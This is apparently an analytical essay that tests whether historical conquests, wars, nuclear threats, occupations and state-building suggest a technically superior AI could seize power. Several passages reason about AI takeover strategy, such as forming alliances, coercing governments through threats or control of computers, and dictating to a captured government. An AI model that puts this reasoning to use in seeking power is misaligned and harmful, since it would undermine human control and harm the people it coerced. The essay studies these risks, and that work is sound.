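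Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast, fits Kokotajlo's description well. He landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men, took 300 of them inland to look for gold and lost contact with his ships. The survivors built boats and tried to sail to Mexico. Storms, hunger and disease killed nearly all of them, and four of the 300 reached Spanish territory eight years after the landing.

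Hernando de Soto's failure is harder for Kokotajlo to explain, because de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and 200 horses, a much larger force than Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He also used Pizarro's method, seizing one chief after another to obtain food and porters. But each chief controlled only a small area, so a captive was useless once the army left his territory. In 1540 a captive chief named Tascalusa led de Soto into an ambush at Mabila, in what is now Alabama. The Spaniards killed a great many people there but lost much of their baggage. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico. Kokotajlo suggests that experience and cunning are the missing explanation for the conquests, but they did not help de Soto much where there was no empire to capture.

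The Spaniards found a large population to rule in southern Chile but never subdued it. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into the land of the Mapuche. In 1553 a Mapuche army killed him and all the Spaniards with him. Its leader, Lautaro, had learned Spanish tactics while serving as Valdivia's groom. The Mapuche soon had cavalry too. In 1598 they killed another governor, who as a young officer had captured the last Inca ruler, and over the next few years they drove the Spaniards out of seven towns. Spain accepted a frontier at the Biobío River in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied their land in the late nineteenth century.

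The Mapuche had time to adapt, unlike the Aztecs and Incas. They also had no emperor whose capture would paralyse them and no tax system that a conqueror could take over. The Incas had failed to conquer them too. Modern states resemble the Inca Empire in some ways and the Mapuche in others. An intruder might control a whole country's payments through one central system, but the country's police, courts, companies and local governments would not all take the intruder's orders.

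Albuquerque also failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea. He attacked it in March 1513 with 20 ships, 1,700 Portuguese and 800 soldiers from the Malabar coast. The ladders broke as his men climbed the walls, and he withdrew after losing at least 100 men. Aden was one of his main targets because merchants who used the Red Sea could carry spices to Europe without paying Portugal. Portugal never gained lasting control of the route, although Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, the year of this defeat.

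### Whether the conquerors' superiority was narrow

None of the conquerors was a technical expert. Cortés had worked as a notary, and Pizarro could not read. They used swords, guns and ships that other people had designed, and the smiths and shipwrights who made this equipment did not become rulers of Mexico or Peru. Cortés stood out for his ability to hold a mutinous army together, judge which local rulers would change sides and talk his way out of danger. He combined a modest technical lead with considerable political skill, which is almost the reverse of AI's narrow superiority in mathematics and programming.

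The conquerors also relied on others for much of what they lacked. Cortés could negotiate only because he had interpreters, above all Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. She and his allies also supplied local knowledge. Kokotajlo acknowledges that claiming to represent a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience with the emperors. An AI already knows the languages and a great deal about the societies it would be dealing with, so it would start with better information than Cortés had. But it would find it harder to claim to represent a legitimate ruler, unless a government or company had given it that role.

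The conquests are therefore weak evidence that technical superiority alone brings political power, but much better evidence that people with a modest technical lead and good political judgement can sometimes gain far more power than their numbers would suggest. Their relevance to AI depends largely on whether AI becomes good at making alliances.

### Possibility and frequency

Three successes refute the claim that a small force can never conquer a large state. We cannot estimate from them how often one succeeds, because Kokotajlo looked for conquerors who had won. His correct prediction that he would find a third shows that several such forces succeeded, but not how many failed.

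Suppose ten expeditions each have an independent 20% chance of conquering an empire. The chance that at least two succeed is 62%. If two did, historians would describe two astonishing conquests, even though any given expedition was likely to fail. The same arithmetic is less comforting for AI, since thousands of systems might have an opportunity to seize power and one success could be enough.

People learn from earlier attempts at conquest, so the attempts are not independent. In the sixteenth century this mostly helped the invaders. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico, whereas Atahualpa apparently did not know that Tenochtitlan had fallen 11 years before he met the Spaniards. A failed AI takeover would warn the defenders too, if they recognised it as an attempt. Estimating the odds of success from history would require a full list of expeditions, including those that left almost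 no records because nobody came back.

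## Technology and victory in datasets of wars and threats

Political scientists have tried to list every war and military threat since 1800, including the failures. No such list exists for the sixteenth century. A technical lead might help one side win battles, pacify a population or get concessions by threat, and the evidence for these three effects differs a good deal.

### Winning battles

Modern weapons quickly destroy troops who move in the open. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the outcome of battles since about 1900 has therefore depended heavily on force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. He calls the most effective methods the modern system. *Transformation* (Owens 2006), a review of the book, lists cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing fire and combined arms among the system's parts.

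Suppose 30 soldiers have to cross a field towards a machine gun. If they walk forward in a line, most die. Under the modern system they split into small groups, and one group fires at the gunners to keep their heads down while another runs to the next ditch. Artillery and tanks deal with targets that rifles can't. Defenders dig in, hide, and keep reserves well behind the front, so that attackers who break through run into fresh troops. This requires junior officers who act without waiting for orders, and Owens notes that an autocratic ruler may not want to give them that freedom.

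Biddle tested the theory on three battles that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British near the Somme with very few tanks and much the same weapons as in the previous three years of stalemate. They still advanced up to 40 miles in about two weeks, because their infantry used the new methods and the British had too many men near the front line. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, in Normandy, with more than 1,000 tanks and a huge force of bombers. Their tanks advanced in dense formations, with too little infantry, against a deep German defence. The British gained about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks.

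The third case, the Gulf War of 1991, looks like the best evidence that technology brings victory. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, notes that 795,000 Coalition troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks and lost only 240 people. Israel had lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a famously one-sided victory. In the Battle of 73 Easting, 9 American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

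Biddle doubts that equipment alone explains this. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. American marines attacked in 1960s tanks without thermal sights or the latest armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern tanks almost always lose mock battles to a resident force that plays an enemy with Soviet tanks, though the resident force knows the ground better.

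The Iraqis also made serious mistakes. They piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which showed the Americans where the tanks were and did not stop shells. Their outposts gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another air raid and left their tanks for the shelters. These mistakes would have hurt any army, but they did far more damage against an enemy that could see through a sandstorm and hit a tank from two miles away. Biddle concludes that skill and technology were complements, because the low losses required both a large gap in skill and the new technology.

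Researchers reconstructed the battle of 73 Easting in a computer simulation and reran it with changes. Biddle (1997) reports in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that American losses rose about tenfold when the Americans had less advanced technology and the Iraqis made the same mistakes. Biddle thinks that if the Iraqis had made no mistakes, Coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the high forecasts made before the war. But the simulation assumes that troops perform as well as Americans unless the user adds errors, so an Iraqi army without mistakes was an American-quality army with Iraqi tanks. Biddle accepts that partial improvements would have helped the Iraqis very little. Few armies reach the American standard, so a technological lead like the Coalition's would still be devastating against most opponents.

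The political scientist Daryl Press argues that either the Coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough for a one-sided victory. At the Burqan oil field, marines without the best equipment repelled an Iraqi attack. At Wadi al-Batin, Press says, Iraqi tanks hit American ones at close range but could not penetrate their armour. Biddle replies that defending at Burqan was much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks shot very badly, scoring no more than about 11 hits between them, but still knocked out four American tanks.

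Biddle makes a stronger argument than Press about casualties. But he is trying to explain why so few Coalition soldiers died, and he says nobody was surprised that the Coalition won. Press may well be right that technology would have been enough for the Coalition to take control of the battlefield.

Biddle's statistical tests cover many more wars and battles. Measures such as population, number of troops and military spending picked the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. No dataset records how well soldiers hid or worked together, so he had to test his theory indirectly. For example, if better weapons do heavy damage to careless armies but barely hurt careful ones, results should become more varied as weapons improve. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, Biddle has observed that predictions based on force employment have had a poor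 record too. Nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's equations either.

Owens's more basic objection is that the German army fought better than its opponents in both world wars but lost both. The Allies had more resources, and German leaders made bad strategic choices. Germany broke through in March 1918 and surrendered less than eight months later.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested newer technology, including AI. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Most of the drones that pilots steered by video never reached their targets. A month later Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that AI guidance could raise the success rate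 of such drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, because a drone that steers itself at the end of its flight no longer needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

Yet the front moved very little. In 2025 Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory. Both sides built millions of drones and copied each other's improvements, often within months. Their soldiers adapted by spreading out, digging in and moving in groups of two or three. This fits Biddle's theory quite well, although drones have also made it much harder to hide. The war offers little evidence of what a large technological lead would do, because neither side had one for long, and the Gulf War is a better guide.

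AI could also weaken Biddle's distinction between technology and skill. Armies now need years to train officers who can coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery under fire. If software could coordinate thousands of drones as well as good officers coordinate their troops, whoever bought the drones and software would get much of this skill with them. An autocrat would also not have to trust any junior officers. An AI with narrow superiority in engineering might then be very good at winning battles.

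### Pacifying a population

An army that has beaten its enemy in the field may still face an insurgency, in which fighters hide among civilians. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about 81% of those before the First World War and about 40% of those after it, although their weapons had improved greatly.

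Lyall and Wilson mainly blame mechanisation. A nineteenth-century army marched on foot and got much of its food from the villages it passed through, so its soldiers constantly dealt with local people and learned who was who. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from outside, lives on large bases and meets civilians from inside armoured vehicles. It has more firepower but knows less about whom to target. It may arrest or kill the wrong people, whose relatives may then join the insurgents, and villagers who help the government can't count on protection. In the data, governments were more likely to lose if their armies were more mechanised, if they were occupying powers, or if their opponents had foreign support. Rough terrain made no clear difference.

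The study also compares two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–2004. The 4th Infantry Division, based around Tikrit, was heavily mechanised and relied a great deal on raids and mass arrests. The 101st Airborne Division had helicopters but few armoured vehicles, and its soldiers patrolled Mosul on foot. The 101st got more information from residents and faced less violence. After it left in early 2004, a much smaller force with wheeled armoured vehicles took over, and that November insurgents overran most of Mosul's police stations.

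The comparison holds the country, the year and the army constant, but much else differed. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region. The commander in Mosul, David Petraeus, set up a local council within weeks of arriving, and might have done so with any kind of division. The force that replaced his had more armour, but it also had too few soldiers. Wilson had been a planner with the 101st, so he knew the case unusually well and may have had some sympathy for his old division.

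Arreguín-Toft (2005), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found a similar decline in a different set of wars. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the result for the stronger side because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He then kept only the wars in which the stronger side was still at least five times as strong.

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
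|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

This measure doesn't include technology, so the table shows that size became a worse guide to victory but only suggests the same about weapons. Arreguín-Toft attributes the change to strategy. When both sides fought conventionally, or both avoided conventional fighting, the stronger side won about 77% of the time. When a conventional army faced guerrillas, or the stronger side attacked civilians while the weaker fought in the open, the stronger side won only about 37% of the time. According to Arreguín-Toft, the pattern holds whatever the weapons technology or type of government. But weak sides choose their strategies, and those that can keep up a guerrilla war for years probably have unusually strong popular support to begin with, which may explain some of the effect.

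MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that politics explains the decline better than armies or strategy. Nineteenth-century colonial powers had determined governments at home, little interference from other great powers and plenty of local collaborators, and they could choose which rebellions to fight. In the twentieth century their voters lost interest, the superpowers were hostile, collaborators disappeared, and colonial rule came to seem less profitable and less legitimate. Armies became mechanised over the same decades, so it is hard to separate the effects of mechanisation and politics by comparing the two centuries. Lyall and Wilson's results for occupiers and foreign support also fit MacDonald's account.

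Mehrl's (2023) *Rage and the Machines* avoids comparing different centuries. It follows conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and compares each one with itself as the government's number of armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers changes. Mehrl found no clear effect on deliberate killing of civilians by governments, although mechanised armies would be expected to kill more civilians if they know less about who the insurgents are. Rebels did kill more civilians when the government had more armour. An increase from no armoured vehicles to nearly five per 100 soldiers was associated with about 190 extra deaths in one version of the model and 590 in another.

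Mehrl reads this as a sign that armour has two effects that roughly cancel out for governments. Armour reduces what governments learn from civilians, but it also makes governments stronger, which wins over people who want to be on the winning side and leaves weakened rebels to rely on terror. The study weakens the case that better equipment generally backfires, but it can't overturn Lyall and Wilson's result because it doesn't measure who won.

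The most useful idea in this research for thinking about AI is that pacification depends on information. Nineteenth-century officers had to get that information from villagers. A modern government might get it from phones, cameras and bank records, all of which an AI could read in any language. That would remove much of the handicap Lyall and Wilson describe, but not the obstacles in MacDonald's account. Even if an AI knew where every insurgent was, it might still find few collaborators, and people might regard its rule as even less legitimate than a foreign empire's.

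### The atomic monopoly

Threats could bring a state power without it having to occupy territory. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage in those years, or been able to get one. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also just attacked it, and Japan's navy and many of its cities were already in ruins.

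President Harry Truman's government, not the scientists who had built the atomic bomb, decided how to use the American monopoly on it. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next four years Washington failed to get free elections in Poland, Romania or Bulgaria, or Soviet acceptance of its plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city supplied, and Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months.

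The best candidate for a success is the Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran in 1946. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one. The bomb may also have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one.

Defenders of the bomb's political value can reply that the monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Crews needed days to assemble each one, only about 30 aircraft could drop them, and Stalin's spies gave him some idea of the shortage. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but thought it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously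 weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

Truman was also very reluctant to use the atomic bomb again. He told advisers in 1948 that it was not a military weapon, because it killed women and children. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, had suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, but Truman never made that threat.

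These are good reasons not to treat 1945–1949 as a test of overwhelming superiority. An AI with thousands of weapons and no scruples would be in a stronger position than Truman. But the United States also had about half the world's industrial output and powerful allies, which an AI might lack. The episode shows that even a famous technical lead can end before its holder has worked out how to exploit it.

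### What nuclear threats have achieved

Studies of later threats have larger samples but still disagree. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2013) studied compellence, which means making another country change what it is doing, whereas deterrence means persuading it not to start something. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Matthew Kroenig, 2013) examined crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

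| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 | 26 pairs of opponents in 20 crises, 1945–2001 |
| Comparison | Countries with and without nuclear weapons | The side with more nuclear weapons and the side with fewer |
| Meaning of success | The target gives in to the demands | A country achieves its main aims in the crisis |
| Success rates | About 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without | 54% with more weapons, 15% with fewer |

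Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best if the country making it could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They can destroy a disputed province but can't occupy it, and using them would bring worldwide condemnation and perhaps retaliation. Kroenig argues that crises are contests in taking risks. Both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but the side with more weapons expects to suffer somewhat less, so it can take greater risks.

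The two results are partly compatible. Kroenig counts it as a success when a country keeps what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Nuclear weapons could be useful for defending the status quo but poor at changing it. Kroenig's sample is small, and some crises supply several pairs of opponents, so the 26 results are not independent. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may have a selection effect. If countries usually give a nuclear power what it wants before it makes a threat, the recorded threats will be the ones aimed at unusually stubborn opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, but nobody can list the demands that nuclear powers never had to make.

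Sechser's earlier article, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), gives another reason why strong countries' threats fail. A target that gives in once may face further demands, and it has more to fear from them when the challenger is stronger, so refusing can be sensible even if the first demand is small. An AI that threatened people would have this problem in an extreme form, since they would have little reason to trust its promise to make no more demands.

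Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory is less reassuring about hacking, because someone who controls a company's computers already holds what the company wants back and would lose almost nothing by carrying out a threat to erase its files. Criminals who lock up companies' data collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year in ransom, but they have not gained control of the companies, which still answer to their owners after paying.

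### Destroying and governing

American forces took Baghdad in April 2003, three weeks after invading Iraq, with fewer than 150 American deaths. The next month the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party from their jobs. American forces spent the following years fighting an insurgency that many former Iraqi soldiers joined. In Japan in 1945, the Americans kept the emperor and governed through the existing ministries. Officials carried out orders because they came from their usual superiors, and there was no insurgency. Japan and Iraq differed in many other ways, including how united their people were, but the United States had an overwhelming military advantage in both countries, so that advantage can't explain why one occupation went so much better than the other.

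Attacks in early 2026 removed the leaders of Venezuela and Iran but left their governments in place. On 3 January American forces disabled air defences around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, with the same army and ministries, and soon accepted American terms for selling the country's oil. On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American military, which used AI to help sort intelligence, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son to succeed him about a week later, and Iranian forces stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

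In both countries, the attackers could find and remove the head of state, which Truman could not have done to Stalin. They got concessions quickly only in Venezuela, where officials already obeyed the successor, who was willing to make them. An AI that could do great damage but could not run a country would therefore do better to leave a government in place and dictate to it. It would then need to find leaders who would rather comply than resist, and whose officials would still obey them after they complied.

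## State capacity and the use of technology

State capacity is how well a government can tax, administer, enforce its decisions and organise large projects. The Japanese ministries that the Americans took over in 1945, for example, could collect taxes, ration food and keep a register of almost every household. Many historians and economists use state capacity to explain why some states turned a technical lead into lasting power and others didn't.

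### Measuring state capacity

Economists usually measure state capacity by tax revenue, because collecting taxes takes officials, records and a population that mostly pays. Rich countries have more to tax, so *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) expresses revenue per person in days of an urban worker's wages. The English government took 1.5 days' wages per person in 1500 and 15.5 by the 1780s, while the Ottoman figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5.

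Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the province's annual tax revenue from the same land and people. It replaced tax farmers, private contractors who bought the right to collect taxes, with salaried officials, and suppressed the assembly that had defended regional interests.

Another measure of state capacity is administrative reach, or how much of the country a government's officials and records cover. In Ming China, imperial officials stayed out of the villages, and most districts sent in their old tax reports as new ones. Modern researchers can look for similar problems in a census, since far too many recorded ages end in 0 or 5 where record-keeping is poor.

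Neither measure separates what a government can do from what it needs to do. Ming China faced few foreign threats that required high taxes, and a state with plenty of oil can pay for an army without taxing anyone.

### Gunpowder and the cost of war

Europeans fought constantly in the Middle Ages without building strong states. Gennaioli and Voth argue that gunpowder changed this by making wars depend on money. After 1400, cannons could bring down in hours a castle wall that had once withstood a year's siege. Engineers responded with low fortresses of earth and brick that could absorb cannon fire but were immensely expensive. Wars became long series of sieges, and soldiers with firearms needed year-round training and pay. Permanent navies followed after 1650. In the eighteenth century, even a small English warship cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies.

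Gennaioli and Voth's model uses a version of Tullock's contest formula in which each side's strength is its tax revenue, so the exponent m measures how much money matters. Suppose two otherwise equal kings collect 100 and 50 a year. The winner of a war gets both revenues, but the fighting destroys a tenth of the total.

| m | Richer king's chance of winning | Richer king's expected revenue after a war | Poorer king's expected revenue after a war |
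|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 70 | 65 |
| 1 | 67% | 90 | 45 |
| 2 | 80% | 108 | 27 |

At m = 0.1 the poorer king gains by attacking, since he expects 65 instead of the 50 he has in peacetime. At m = 1 neither king gains from war, and at m = 2 the richer one does. So when money hardly matters in war, a king who improves his tax system mainly makes himself a more attractive target. When money matters a great deal, he has to tax well or risk being conquered. This is much harder for kings whose nobles and regions resist central taxation, and in the model, rulers of badly divided countries stop competing.

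To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won fewer than half of its battles, and a larger lead in revenue didn't help. After 1650, the richer side usually won, and it won more often when its lead was larger. Differences in population had no clear effect. Over the whole period, a revenue lead one standard deviation larger than average raised the chance of victory only from about 54% to 63%.

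The gap between states also widened. After 1650, taxes fell relative to wages in a third of 50-year periods for divided states and an eighth for cohesive ones. Poland's nobles could block reform because their assembly required unanimity. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth in 1780, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country. Most states that fell behind survived, though, including Spain and the Ottoman Empire.

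The evidence that 1650 was a turning point is weaker than it looks. Once Gennaioli and Voth control for population, allies and naval battles, only 38 battles remain from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 after, but each figure has a standard error of more than 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The results for states rest on only 53 observations. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory rather than measuring cause and effect.

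### Why Europeans kept improving their guns

Hoffman, who doubts that smallpox decided the Spanish conquests, also explains where Europe's better weapons came from. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* he compares European politics to a tournament in which rulers fought again and again for territory, trade and glory. Four conditions had to hold together for centuries:

1. Rulers fought often.
2. They spent heavily on war.
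3. They relied on gunpowder, which was new enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.
4. Few obstacles kept them from adopting better weapons and tactics, including their enemies'.

Hoffman's model explains the first two conditions. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, and each must pay a fixed cost b to take part. Each unit of military force costs one ruler c₁ and the other c₂, where c₂ is the higher. These costs include the political trouble of raising taxes. The ruler with the higher cost will fight only if

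P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If b is 15 and both rulers have the same costs, they will go to war over any prize worth at least 60. If one ruler's costs are double the other's, the prize must be worth at least 135. Neighbours with very unequal costs therefore tend to stay at peace and learn little about guns. When war breaks out, the two sides together raise P/(c₁ + c₂) units of force, so rulers who can raise taxes at low cost fight bigger wars and learn more from them.

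Hoffman argues that every other major power lacked at least one of these conditions. China was usually a single empire with low taxes, and its most dangerous enemies were nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. Eighteenth-century India had frequent wars, but local elites kept rulers from collecting enough revenue. Japan was at peace for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns.

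The historian Walter Scheidel, reviewing *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, finds Hoffman's argument mostly convincing but thinks it underrates geography. Hoffman attributes Europe's division into rival states to its political and religious history. Scheidel points out that western Europe was also far from the Eurasian steppe, so it was less likely to be conquered by nomads or to form a huge empire to resist them. This changes the ultimate cause of the rivalry but not Hoffman's tournament model. Guillaume Daudin raises a more serious difficulty in his review of the book, noting that the value of the prize was subjective. Nobody can measure how much a king wanted glory except by how often he fought for it, so the model can explain frequent wars too easily. Sharman, who thinks Europeans in Asia survived mostly by deferring to local powers, would also dispute how much their military lead achieved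 before the nineteenth century.

If Hoffman is right, the tournament gave European states a lasting advantage over people outside it but little over each other, because they copied each other's improvements. Competition between AI developers has several of the same features, including a valuable prize, similar rivals and fast copying. It could leave the leading companies roughly level with each other but far ahead of governments that do not take part.

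### Song China

The Song dynasty, which ruled most of China from 960, was the world's leading technical power. An official manual of 1044 contained the earliest known recipes for gunpowder. Song soldiers used bombs and fire lances, which were bamboo tubes that shot flame at close range. In 1161, a fleet of paddle-wheel warships armed with explosive bombs stopped an invasion across the Yangzi River. Yet the dynasty lost northern China to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, in 1127, and the Mongols destroyed what was left of it in 1279.

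A simple account based on weak taxation doesn't fit the Song, who collected a larger share of China's output than later dynasties did, much of it in cash from trade and state monopolies. The Song also had the rivals that Hoffman's theory requires. The historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese states innovated quickly when they fought each other and fell behind Europe only after long periods of peace. Hoffman, Inkster and colleagues (2018) treat his work as a challenge to received wisdom about China in *The Gunpowder Age*, a joint review of his book of the same name.

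The Song were defeated partly because their military technology spread. When the Jurchen took the Song capital in 1127, they also took its arsenals and craftsmen. A century later the Jurchen were throwing iron bombs at the Mongols, who defeated them and took their engineers in turn. The Song had also lost the northern pastures where they could have bred cavalry horses.

The Mongols were exceptionally good at using other people's skills. Liu Zheng, a Song general who had defected, helped them build a river navy. From 1268 they besieged Xiangyang, the fortress city that protected the middle Yangzi. It held out for about five years, until two engineers from Persia built stone-throwing machines more powerful than any in China. The city's commander, Lü Wenhuan, surrendered and joined the Mongols. He then persuaded officers along the river, many of whom had served under his family, to surrender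 too.

Politics inside the Song state made this easier. In 1263 the chief minister, Jia Sidao, began forcing landowners to sell part of their estates to the government to help feed the army. The policy brought in resources but angered the elite whose loyalty the dynasty needed. A government can therefore extract revenue effectively and still lose the cooperation of the people who run it.

The Song held out against the Mongols for more than 40 years, longer than almost anyone else. Their walls, ships and bombs surely helped delay their defeat, but this technical lead couldn't stop the Mongols from recruiting Song experts and generals.

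### Adopting other people's inventions

The Mongols invented very little of what they used at Xiangyang. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain who manages to adopt new ways of fighting. In this theory, the spread of an innovation depends on its financial intensity (how much money it takes) and the organisational capital it needs (an organisation's ability to change its structure and habits).

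| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high at first, lower later | Low | Great powers first, then some poorer states; many others relied on the United States |
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies; most preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High for established groups | Al-Qaeda, but not the Provisional IRA or the Basque group ETA |

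Past success can make it harder to adopt an innovation that requires reorganisation. The IRA and ETA had experienced members, settled methods and several layers of leaders who could block a change. Established powers can also lose their lead when an innovation makes old equipment obsolete. In 1906 Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship outdated, including Britain's own. Germany had fewer old ships and was able to narrow Britain's lead.

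The theory is hard to test because organisational capital is difficult to observe in advance. If a researcher infers that a navy had little of it from the navy's failure to adopt carriers, the explanation is circular.

Meiji Japan shows how much a state may have to reorganise to adopt new technology. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan had no modern navy, and about 270 lords ran their own domains with their own taxes and soldiers. Rebels overthrew the shogun in 1868 in the name of the emperor. In 1871 the new government replaced the domains with prefectures run by officials it appointed. Two years later it introduced conscription and a cash tax of 3% of the assessed value of each plot of land, which required a national survey. In 1876 it ended the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warriors. Some of them rebelled the next year, and a conscript army defeated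 them.

When Japan went to war with China in 1894, China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships with heavier armour than any Japanese ship. The fleet still lost five ships in the main battle, off the Yalu River, while Japan lost none. China's other fleets mostly stayed out of the war because they answered to different regional governors. In 1905 Japan used British-built battleships to destroy a Russian fleet at Tsushima, in a war that it financed largely with foreign loans. The economic historian Jari Eloranta argues that Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* pays too little attention to such borrowing, and Japan's experience supports him. A government with a reliable land tax could borrow in London and New York to buy ships that its own yards could not yet build.

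Japan was also unusually well prepared. Many of its people could read, and the domains already collected heavy taxes, so the new government mostly had to centralise existing state capacity rather than create it. Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and China also bought modern weapons and reformed their governments in the nineteenth century, with much less success. Japan is an example of what reorganisation can achieve, but its case alone can't be used to estimate how often reorganisation works.

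Money is less of an obstacle to using an AI model than to training one, since anyone can rent a good model by the token. Rebuilding a tax office or an army around the model may be harder than paying for it. A new organisation that AI systems designed for themselves would have no old habits or reluctant managers to overcome, which could give it an advantage over the institutions it competed with.

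### Inventing technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, one useful in almost every industry, most benefits the countries that spread it most widely through their economies, even if others invent more. Spreading it takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians.

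The rival view is that a country gains power by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, called leading sectors, which earn it monopoly profits and put it ahead of its rivals while the industries are young. A government that held this view would support its best laboratories and try to stop their secrets from leaking, while one that agreed with Ding would spend more on training people to use what the laboratories produced.

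Ding compares the theories across three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had inventors such as Trevithick, but Ding gives more weight to its many mechanics, who could build, adapt and repair machines in every trade. In the second, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, and by 1913 it manufactured more than twice as much as Germany. In the third, Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States trained more software engineers, used computers more widely and kept its economic lead.

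These are only three cases, and each has other explanations. The United States had about 50% more people than Germany in 1913, and far more land, coal and oil. Leading sectors can also matter more in war than in peacetime growth. After the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in 1914, German chemists' new method of making ammonia kept the army supplied with explosives. Germany still lost the war, but it might have had to stop fighting years earlier without its chemical industry.

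Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), an interview with Ding, applies the theory to the rivalry between the United States and China and treats implementation as more important than innovation. In the book, Ding judged that the United States was better placed than China to develop the necessary skills because its computer scientists were spread more widely across the economy. He accepts that forecasts about AI are speculative, since the theory applies only if AI proves to be a general-purpose technology.

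A country can lead in inventing AI without leading in its everyday use. Microsoft estimated that about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 28% in the United States. The United States ranked 24th in the world, although American companies had built most of the leading models. These figures are a poor test of Ding's theory, because they include anyone who uses a chatbot, whereas the theory concerns how factories, hospitals and offices work. The Emirates are also too small to become a great power through adoption alone.

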